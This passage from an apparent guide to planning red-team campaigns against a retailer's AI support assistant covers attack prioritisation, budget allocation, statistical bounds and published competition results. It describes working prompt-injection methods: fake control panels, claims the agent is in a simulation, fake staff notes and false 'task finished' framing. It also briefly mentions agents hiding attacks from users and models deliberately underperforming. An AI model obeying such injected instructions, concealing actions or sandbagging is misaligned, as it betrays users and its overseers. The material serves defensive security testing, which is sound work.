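The remaining possibility is that practitioners overrate prompt injection. Mend.io, which sells application-security tools, argues that practitioners think about attackers, while the most expensive recorded failures involve no attacker. The claim about practitioners is plausible, but the claim about expense goes beyond the data, because OWASP's ranking used how often failures occurred, and a frequent failure can cost little. Prompt injection may still do less damage than its reputation suggests. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found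 on public websites were crude, and few worked.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about records that are not yet public:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Defences are working | Logs with many attempts and few successes, and far more successes when testers switch the defences off |
| Under-reporting | Many more successful attacks in the private files of companies, insurers and incident responders than in public databases |
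| Poor attribution | A higher count after experts relabel the same incidents by how the attacker got in |
| Overrated risk | Few attempts and little damage, even at weakly defended products with good logs |

More than one of these can be true. The relabelling is easiest because the records already exist, and the advisories suggest it would raise the count. The second row depends on companies sharing data about their losses, which they mostly have no reason to do.

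A retailer can collect some of this evidence from its own systems. It can search a year of contact-form messages for text addressed to an AI, and search its order lookups for requests unrelated to the customer's question. It can also run the same attacks against a test copy with the filters on and then off. If the attacks fail both times, something other than the filters is stopping them. If they succeed only with the filters off, the filters are blocking them, and the team should test how easily an attacker can get around the filters.

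Only the last of the four explanations would justify moving indirect prompt injection down the retailer's list. The other three imply that the public count understates the danger. The evidence for the last explanation is no better than for the others, so a sensible team would keep the category in the campaign and admit that its 5% is a guess.

The retailer can leave misinformation out of the security assessment. The incident data are a good reason to check the assistant's answers, but the people who maintain the help articles can keep doing that.

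### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Its rules seem useful for ranking attack categories, especially by impact, because they show how much a company will pay for each kind of flaw. If an AI developer pays a large sum for a report that an agent leaked someone's data, it presumably considers such leaks serious.

An exclusion is harder to interpret, so a team shouldn't drop a category only because a bounty programme excludes it. A company may refuse reports of jailbreaks because it thinks they do little harm, but also because it would receive thousands of near-identical reports, because it can't patch a single new wording, or because another team handles them. Rewards also reflect supply, since a company has to pay more for flaws that few people can find.

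A retailer that rents its model can use the developer's rules to see which findings the developer will accept and which the retailer will have to handle itself. These rules change, so the team should read the current version before the campaign starts and check that it permits the planned tests.

### What the law requires

If the law requires a company to address a kind of attack, the team can't cut that category, even if its expected loss is low.

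The main European rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. It requires these systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

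The duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates, and they depend on why the system counts as high-risk:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law (Annex I) | An AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

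The examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law. The rules generally apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A shop's support assistant isn't among the listed uses. It is also unlikely to qualify by the product-safety route, because under the new regulation software intended solely to assist users doesn't perform a safety function. Article 15 therefore probably won't bind the retailer. It would matter to the recruiter in David C's example, who uses a model to score CVs, and it could matter to the retailer if the assistant started deciding which customers could buy on credit.

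Even a company that falls under Article 15 can't simply turn it into a test plan. The article doesn't name prompt injection. Its reference to "unauthorised" third parties fits an outsider who plants instructions in a contact form fairly well, but it applies less clearly to a customer who types them into a chat he is allowed to use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

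Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a system that meets them will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Other laws apply regardless of what the AI Act requires. The retailer has to protect its customers' personal data against any kind of loss, and the Air Canada ruling suggests that it can't disown what its chatbot promises. These duties raise the estimated impact of data theft and false promises, but they don't specify which attacks to try.

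### Good and bad reasons to leave a category out

The best reason to omit a category is that an attacker has no way to carry out the attack, as with poisoning the training data at a retailer that trains no model. A team can also leave out what others have already tested, such as the retailer's website. It should first check when they tested it and whether they included the refund tool, which may be newer than their last test.

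The team may have no authority to test some targets. The retailer can let its testers attack its own assistant, but not the model developer's servers. The team should tell whoever does have the authority, because the risk remains. Being unable to fix a problem is a weaker reason to leave out a category. The retailer can't retrain its model to resist jailbreaks, but it can add a filter or rent a different model, and it needs test results to decide whether it should.

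Finally, the owner may accept a risk. The retailer may not mind if a customer gets a pasta recipe from its assistant. OWASP advises removing attacks whose success the owner would accept, but keeping them in reserve in case the product or the owner's tolerance changes. The owner has to make that decision, since testers would only be guessing which risks the company can tolerate.

Lacking a tool is a poor reason to leave out a category. Each testing tool that OWASP lists covers only some of the threats, so a team that tests only what its tool supports lets the tool's maker choose its categories. Some attacks, such as the kettle attack, need no special software.

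Difficulty of scoring is also a poor basis for ranking categories, because it has no bearing on how much damage an attack would do. A program can check whether a reply contains a certain address more easily than it can judge whether a promise of free kettles would embarrass the company, and some harmful outputs need a person or another model to assess them. Those tests are slower and more expensive, which the team can reasonably take into account when it plans its time.

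A lack of recorded attacks is also a weak reason to drop a category, especially if the company doesn't keep the logs in which an attack would appear. The retailer may have no record of stolen addresses because nobody has stolen any, or because the chat software doesn't log which images it loads.

### Reporting what the team left out

In its guidance on testing agents, OWASP states that "coverage gaps are findings". It says much the same about systems that retrieve documents, where an untested path into the index shouldn't pass as safe. In practice, an omission belongs in the list of problems, with a person responsible for it, because a line about scope at the back of the report is easy to miss.

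Suppose the retailer's team runs out of time before it tests costly requests. In a useful entry, the team would state that it sent no such requests and had ranked the category third of three, using a guessed likelihood. It would give the worst plausible result, a large bill or slow service on a busy day, and name the manager who can set a spending limit and a date for deciding whether to test. The manager may well set the limit that afternoon, which would make reporting the gap more useful than reporting many successful attacks.

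The entry for an untested category shouldn't claim that the assistant is vulnerable, because nobody knows whether it is. A summary table should say "Not tested" rather than show a blank or a green tick, since the words take up hardly any more room and are much harder to misread.

The same applies to partial gaps. OWASP wants a report to state which layers of the system the team tested, how deeply, and with how many attacks. If the team planted instructions in the contact form but not in delivery notes, "indirect prompt injection: tested" would be misleading. The report should list the two paths separately and mark the delivery notes as untested.

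The report should also include the ranking and mark which figures are guesses. If someone later finds hidden instructions in a batch of contact-form messages, the retailer can replace the 5% with a better figure and see whether it would have chosen the same categories.

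## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and depth

Once the retailer's team has chosen its attack categories, it has to decide how much effort each one gets. Breadth is the number of categories in the campaign, and depth is the effort within one category. The budget is fixed, so an extra hour on the contact form means an hour less on refund fraud.

### A simple model

Let v be the severity of a flaw, in any unit of loss, and q the chance that the product has that flaw. If it does, p is the chance that a single attempt finds it. All of n attempts miss an existing flaw with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected value of testing a category is:

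v × q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

One more attempt adds:

v × q × p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The extra attempt helps only if the flaw exists, the earlier attempts missed it, and this one finds it. Here are invented figures for three outcomes the retailer wants to prevent. The retailer could base the severity scores on the costs in its ranking, with one point for every $20,000.

| Category and outcome | v | q | p | First attempt adds | Each later attempt adds |
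|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection sends addresses to an outsider | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5% less than the last |
| Direct injection shows a customer other people's orders | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2% less than the last |
| Planted false information sends customers to a scammer | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 10% less than the last |

The best plan assigns each attempt to the category with the largest next gain. The first ten attempts go to indirect injection. Its next gain is then slightly below 0.15, so the eleventh goes to false information. The fiftieth attempt is the first to go to direct injection. Of the first 100 attempts, 49 go to indirect injection, 32 to direct injection and 19 to false information.

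No other split does better under these assumptions. A plan's value is the sum of the gains from its attempts, and an attempt in one category doesn't change the gains in another. Gains within a category shrink with each attempt, so taking the largest available gain each time collects the 100 largest overall.

| Indirect injection | Direct injection | False information | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
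| 49 | 32 | 19 | 6.84 |
| 34 | 33 | 33 | 6.55 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4.97 |

A team certain to find every flaw would score 8.5. The near-equal split scores only 4% below the best split, while putting everything into the top category scores 27% below it. With these figures, the team can be quite wrong about q and p and still lose little, as long as it doesn't abandon two of the categories. An equal split would do worse if the list were padded with categories that hardly matter.

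Attempts also take different amounts of time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to plant a message in the contact form and wait for the search index to pick it up, but one minute to type into the chat. The team should then compare gains per minute. Direct injection starts at 0.04 a minute, against 0.025 for indirect injection and 0.015 for false information, so it moves from last place to first and gets the first 24 attempts.

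The model also assumes that the team fixes the split in advance. A team that finds the indirect injection flaw on its third attempt can move the remaining 46 attempts to other categories, so a team that adapts as it goes should beat 6.84.

### What a clean result means

If the team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At a 1% rate, 300 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would happen less often. After n attempts with no successes, the bound is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high when n is small, giving 30% for 10 attempts when the exact bound is 26%.

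If the true success rate were 1%, the upper bound, an attacker with 300 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. For any n, a clean result from n tries can't rule out a flaw that an attacker would probably find in the same number of tries. The retailer's customers can try more often than its testers can, unless something limits their messages or somebody notices the attempts.

The model can also be used to interpret a clean result. After 49 unsuccessful attempts at indirect injection, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 7%. After 32 unsuccessful attempts at direct injection, the chance of a flaw there falls only from 20% to 12%, because each attempt had little chance of finding anything. The team would report "no successful attacks" for both, though it has learned much more about indirect injection.

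Either calculation applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.05%. He accepts that training by AI developers seems to have made such attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

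### Better attacks and more attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a US government experiment from January 2025 that compared better attacks with more attempts. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

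The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. A team that had run only the old attacks, however many times, would have underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

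The staff also tested five malicious tasks, attempting each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Success rates and potential harm varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and would let an attacker do almost anything next. Stealing a large amount of the user's data worked much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason. The retailer should likewise keep separate results for refunds and stolen addresses.

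*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually failed in every scenario. Participants made an average of about 1,900 attempts for each pairing of model and scenario, far more than a retailer's team could make by hand.

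In that competition, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, which suggests that p is higher for indirect injections. For forbidden actions, the nearest equivalent of an unauthorised refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose what to attack, and the scenarios differed, so the attack route may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason to give the contact form more than an equal share of the budget.

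*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Only 3.2% succeeded, partly because in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24, although the attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

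Newer models can be harder still to attack. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from its competitions. Fifteen attempts produced at least one working attack on Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. A sensible p for one rented model could therefore be badly wrong for another, so the retailer should revise its plan if it changes models.

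The same system card shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and broke 7 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and broke 36 scenarios.

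The stronger attacker therefore succeeded in at least 29 of the 33 scenarios that had withstood 200 attempts. By the 3/n rule, 200 failed attempts would have put the upper bound on the attack success rate for each scenario at 1.5%. Anthropic considers this test more permissive than real conditions because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but the bound clearly didn't hold for a better attacker.

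### When nobody knows p

The model assumes the team knows the chance that one attempt will succeed. In practice the team has to guess, and a single figure for a whole category is usually wrong because some targets within it are much easier than others. This variation shows up when testers repeat their attempts. The last column below gives the expected result if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

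| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected with a constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20% after 15 | 38% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. In all three tests, repeating the attack helped the attacker much less than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Attacks on easy targets succeed within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly against hard ones.

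The Opus 5 card has an extreme case. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts to get the model to misuse a computer's screen and mouse, but every success came in a single scenario out of 14, where the rate was about 7.5%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a separate chance of success for each harmful request. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that have still not succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N raised to the power −α.

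In one simulation, the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has an average of about 9%. If every request had that average chance, fewer than one in 10,000 would withstand 100 attempts. With the beta distribution, about 26% withstand 100 attempts and about 11% withstand 1,000. Returns therefore fall quickly at first and then very slowly. A team that used the average would stop too early on the hard requests, believing it had almost certainly found everything.

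The researchers also found that the better of two methods can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small changes to the text of a request did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who tried each method once would have picked the one that was weaker over a long attack.

Short tests can still be informative if the team records the results for each target separately. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The paper gives two figures for their average error, 1.25 and 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The retailer may not be able to run 100 attempts at every target, but it can at least record the results for refunds, addresses and fake phone numbers separately.

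### Attempts that affect each other

The 3/n rule requires independent attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested for independence on a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters by running each of 174 prompts twice. The results varied 1.24 times as much as they would have if the attempts were independent, which is fairly close. Repeating a single prompt was less effective than varying it. With a 50% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time, but repeating one prompt lowered that to an estimated 93.6%.

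Two runs per prompt on one small model are weak evidence, and the effect could be much larger elsewhere. In the worst case, every repetition of a prompt gives the same result. Sending 30 prompts ten times each would then count as only 30 attempts, not 300, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%. A report should therefore give the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs.

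People also learn from earlier attempts, which raises p as a campaign goes on. In the 2026 competition, successes against most models grew roughly in line with attempts, but against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models they sped up somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found strategies that worked and were reusing them.

The steady growth doesn't show that the thousandth attempt is as useful to a security team as the first, because the competition counted every success, including repeats of the same trick on the same weakness. The model counts only the first discovery of a flaw. However, the formula's steady decline doesn't account for learning, and a tester who has just seen how the assistant reacts to a planted message may have a better chance on the next attempt.

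### Techniques that work in several categories

A technique that succeeds in one category often works in others, but in the model, an attempt in one category has no effect on the rest. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with almost identical wording and found one group of 63 that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant wrote all 63, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel.

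*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar result from the year before. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

These findings show how far a good technique can spread, but not how reliable it is. The group of 63 contained only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same wording failed. Many techniques also don't transfer between kinds of agent. Across agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen, only one strategy was among the three most successful for more than one kind.

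For the retailer, trying a successful technique in other categories takes little time. If a fake control panel gets the assistant to issue a refund, the tester can change the request to ask for a stranger's order in a few minutes. This is probably much more likely to succeed than a fresh idea, so by the model's rule the tester should try it before doing more work on refunds.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks also transfer between models, mostly from robust models to weaker ones. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

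A retailer would therefore do best to start with attacks that have worked on strong models, but it can't simply download them. The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model, and shared the more dangerous ones only with AI developers and government institutes. Almost any good commercial model could pass a trial built from the public set.

### Dividing the attacks or drawing at random

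Software testers have long compared partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests every class, with random testing, which draws from all possible inputs at once. Partition testing can be worse than random testing, even though it covers every class.

Suppose a team has collected a large number of attack prompts, of which 80% go into the chat and 20% into the contact form. In one of the two groups 2% of the prompts work, and in the other none do. The team can run 100 tests. Its chance of finding at least one working attack is:

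| Where the working attacks are | 100 drawn at random | 50 from each group | 80 chat, 20 contact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Contact form | 33% | 64% | 33% |

Splitting the tests equally between a small and a large group of prompts helps when the working attacks are in the small group and hurts when they are in the large one. If each group's share of the tests matches its share of the prompts, partition testing is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, though the advantage is often small. A larger advantage requires some idea of which groups contain the failures.

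In a security campaign, the share of prompts in each group depends on who happened to collect them. A random sample of 100 of Iyer and colleagues' 507 attack types would include about 74 ways of getting past safety training and only five ways of disrupting the service. The retailer has no reason to want those proportions, and an attacker who is after addresses won't follow them. So the team should divide its attacks into categories and set each category's share based on severity and its guesses about p.

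Keeping contact-form messages and delivery notes in separate categories helps here too, because in a combined category most of the attempts could go to the one that doesn't work.

### A short trial, then depth

Nobody knows p at the start, so the team should use part of its budget to estimate it. It can give every category a short trial and then decide where to go deeper. In the example with 100 attempts, the best plan gives each category at least 19, so the team would have made the ten trial attempts in each category anyway.

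| Category | Chance that ten attempts find an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw before the trial | Chance after ten clean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| Direct injection | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| False information | 65% | 50% | 26% |

Ten clean attempts are some evidence about false information but almost none about direct injection. If the team treated all three results as a pass, it would drop direct injection with little justification. The trial is better for finding easy flaws than for showing that a category needs no further testing.

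The ten attempts should use different techniques, including the strongest the team has, and some should run over several messages. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked GPT-5.2, its jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. A trial using only single messages could have missed most of these successes.

After the trial, the team could choose its next step like this:

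| Result of the trial | Next step |
|---|---|
| A severe attack works | Try the technique in other categories, then measure how often it works and how much the attacker gets |
| A minor attack works | Report it and move on |
| An attack partly works | Vary it, because the chance of success is probably higher than the team thought |
| Nothing works, and a flaw would be severe | Continue to a minimum number of attempts set before the trial |
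| Nothing works, and a flaw would be minor | Stop, and report the number of attempts |

The first row conflicts with the model, in which testing a category further gains nothing once the team has found its flaw. But a real category can contain several flaws, and the retailer may need to know whether an attack works once in two tries or once in 200 before it decides how urgently to act. The extra attempts are worth making only if the results would change what the retailer does. If it would switch off images in the chat window either way, it should do that now and test something else.

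Some evidence supports covering every category before going deeper. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a program that searches for flaws under a fixed number of queries. It starts with prompts in all six categories, keeps those that work or add variety, and must reach a minimum level of coverage. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 flaws, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. Without the coverage requirement, the search developed blind spots in some categories.

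Much of the advantage over the experts probably came from automation, since another automated method found 23. The study also tested only one model, and several of its categories, such as a model deliberately underperforming, don't matter to a retailer. It counted a category as covered only if an attack in it succeeded. That rule wouldn't suit a retailer, because its testers could never cover a category in which the product was secure.

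### Rare and severe flaws

The two-stage plan works badly when a flaw is severe but hard to find. In the example, the team would need 149 attempts, more than its entire budget, for a 95% chance of finding an existing direct injection flaw. If each attempt had only a 0.5% chance of revealing the flaw, the team would need 598 attempts.

Setting a minimum number of attempts for severe categories helps a little. In the best split, direct injection gets 32 attempts, which have only a 48% chance of revealing a flaw if one exists. More attempts would take effort away from categories where the team is more likely to find something.

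The team can often avoid the problem by testing directly whether the damage is possible. For example, a tester can send a request for a stranger's order straight to the order lookup. If the code rejects the request, no chat message can get the order through that lookup. If the code returns the order, the retailer has a serious weakness to fix, even if no one has yet tricked the assistant into exploiting it.

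If one such request settles the matter, the team has 99 attempts left for the other two categories. The best split is 70 for indirect injection and 29 for false information. This raises the expected value from 6.84 to 8.29, out of a possible 8.5, which is far more than any other change to the plan in this example would add.

This works only where ordinary code can enforce the rule. Code can't reliably recognise a promise, so no single request can settle whether the assistant will ever promise a customer free kettles. If the retailer thought such a promise could be very expensive, the team would have to keep trying to extract one, even if a trial on the first morning produced none.

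## Whether more tests in one category find new attack methods

An automated tool attacking the retailer's contact form overnight might succeed 3,000 times. The team can't tell from that number whether the form has many weaknesses or one. If a message that pretends to be from the retailer's staff works, the tool can keep rewording it for as long as someone pays for the attempts. To judge how deeply it has tested a category, the team has to count the different methods that worked, which takes more effort than counting successes.

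### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that learn to write indirect prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning. Each program writes an attack, gets a reward if the target obeys the hidden instruction, and adjusts itself to write more attacks like the ones that worked.

The researchers ran both programs on 560 practice tasks. Each task paired a user's ordinary request with an attacker's hidden instruction, and the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each program's successful attacks, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. One attack used fixed text, and the other two kept rewriting their text for up to about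 250 attempts per task.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attack texts collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of an unseen attack after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith looked like the better attacker, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The successful texts may be repetitive, since PISmith collected about 19 for every task it broke and RL-Hammer about 23.

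The final test was small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the result as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. He and colleagues also ran the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and with a simpler kind of training, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. Converted into tasks hijacked out of 40, the results were:

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
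|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying examples | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four settings, but outside the first row the gaps are only one or two tasks. Even a gap of eight tasks could be luck, since two equally resistant copies would differ by at least that much roughly one time in ten. The researchers also chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates are for known weak spots. The experiment is good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they weaken it.

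### Breaking attacks into methods

He and colleagues think the programs kept reusing a few methods. Once a program finds a trick that works, it can keep earning the reward by using that trick on every task. Both programs include a feature meant to encourage variety, but these features measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied their variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus for less predictable wording shrinks once its attacks start to succeed.

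To test this explanation, the researchers needed to recognise the same method in differently worded attacks. They had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An attack that combined several methods got several explanations. They then turned each explanation into an embedding.

The next step, called sparse dictionary learning, looks for a short list of methods that can be mixed to reproduce all the explanations. It minimises:

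½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the explanations, D contains 32 methods, and Γ contains the weight of each method in each explanation. The first term is small when the mixtures of methods closely match the explanations. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few methods. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. A language model then gave each method a name and a description. In one method, the attacker pretends that the user's task is finished and starts a new one. In another, the attacker presents their request as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

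The researchers could then calculate an Explainability Score, which measures how well the known methods account for a new attack. Software picks the methods that best reproduce the new attack's explanation, and a language model grades how completely they explain it on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is that grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack should score near 1 and a new method near 0.

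The researchers rebuilt each program's list of methods every 25 training steps and used it to score unseen attacks that imitate the formatting of a conversation. A program's score should keep rising if it keeps finding methods that these attacks also use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine checks. The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a method missing from its list, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

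These scores are rough. Each list drew on all of PISmith's earlier successes, so PISmith can't have lost methods, and a fall in its score must come partly from the measurement. He et al. suggest that frequently repeated methods crowded out rare ones. They also didn't check the grader against human judgements, and they scored only one kind of unseen attack.

Their attacker also produced the largest collection on each model, with 8,299 successful texts on Qwen3-4B. Training on its attacks gave the strongest defence in all four settings, where the most successful unseen attack worked between 2.5% and 20% of the time. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself, but its size is a poor measure of how varied its attacks are.

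### From training a defence to assessing a product

He et al. measured how well training on known attacks protects a model against new ones, but the retailer doesn't train its model. A thief needs only one working method to collect refunds, so the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded is useful for an assessment even if every success used the same method. It shows how much an attacker could do with that method.

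The experiment matters more to the retailer once the retailer starts fixing weaknesses. If all 3,000 successful attacks from the overnight run posed as notes from staff, a filter built from them might block fake staff notes but miss a fake control panel. The researchers didn't test filters, so this is an inference from their results on small models.

### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Automated jailbreaks can become less varied in the same way. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning in three runs while also training the target to resist. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of test requests against the original target, up from 4% or less, but the attacks it wrote for any one request were 37% to 39% less varied, measured by the distance between their embeddings.

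Attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14.4% of successes in the first three training rounds and 63.2% in the last three. But in the final round, they made up 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in another, where three other families of attack were also common. Software labeled each attack by matching it to the nearest of seven short descriptions, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

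Removing near-identical texts would not have fixed the narrowing, because even at the end only 13% to 21% of the attacks counted as near-duplicates. The narrowing also took time, and in two runs variety rose before it fell. A team whose tool learns during a run should therefore keep the early successes and consider several short runs instead of one long one.

Changing the target doesn't seem to prevent the narrowing. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updates to the defending model delayed the narrowing, but attackers trained with and without those updates had converged by the 24th iteration.

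### Searching for variety

Some tools search directly for varied attacks. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting attacks from one effective family. The MAP-Elites algorithm avoids this by keeping the best attack of each type in a grid. For the retailer, the rows could be outcomes, such as a refund or a stolen address, and the columns could be methods. The program alters an attack from one cell, assigns the new version to a cell, and keeps it only if it beats the attack already there. A very effective staff note then can't replace a weaker attack that uses a fake control panel, because the two are in different columns.

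According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), Rainbow Teaming (2024) was the first tool to apply this kind of search to attacks on language models. A later tool, described in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), varies a named strategy instead of the text itself. It searches a smaller space, but testers can see from each cell's label which strategy worked. Both tools use grids that can contain only the attack types their designers thought of. *Incremental Speciation* instead groups attacks by how similar their text is, so testers may again mistake new wording for a new method.

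He and colleagues' tests include a useful comparison, because one of their two rewriting attacks, a genetic search, keeps a MAP-Elites grid. The other, called TAP, discards low-scoring candidates as it goes. With about 250 attempts per task each, they hijacked these shares of the 40 tasks on models without the researchers' training:

| Model | TAP | Genetic search with a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
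| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 92.5% |

The searches differ in other ways, so the grid may not explain the whole gap. Still, the genetic search succeeded even though it kept weaker candidates.

Wei and colleagues tested variety against volume more directly. Of the 47 flaws their program found, 12 were new compared with its starting prompts and public benchmarks. The program could keep up to 1,000 prompts and had to keep them varied. The researchers then changed one setting at a time:

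| Setting | Flaws found | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 varied prompts | 47 | 12 |
| No variety requirement | 39 | 6 |
| Up to 2,000 varied prompts | 49 | 12 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 13 |

Doubling the limit added two flaws and no new patterns. Dropping the variety requirement halved the number of new patterns. With no limit, the program found 1.1 flaws per 100 prompts, compared with 4.7 at the original limit. After the first 1,000 prompts, further tests found hardly any new methods. These results come from one program and one model, but they are the closest thing here to a direct answer to this section's question.

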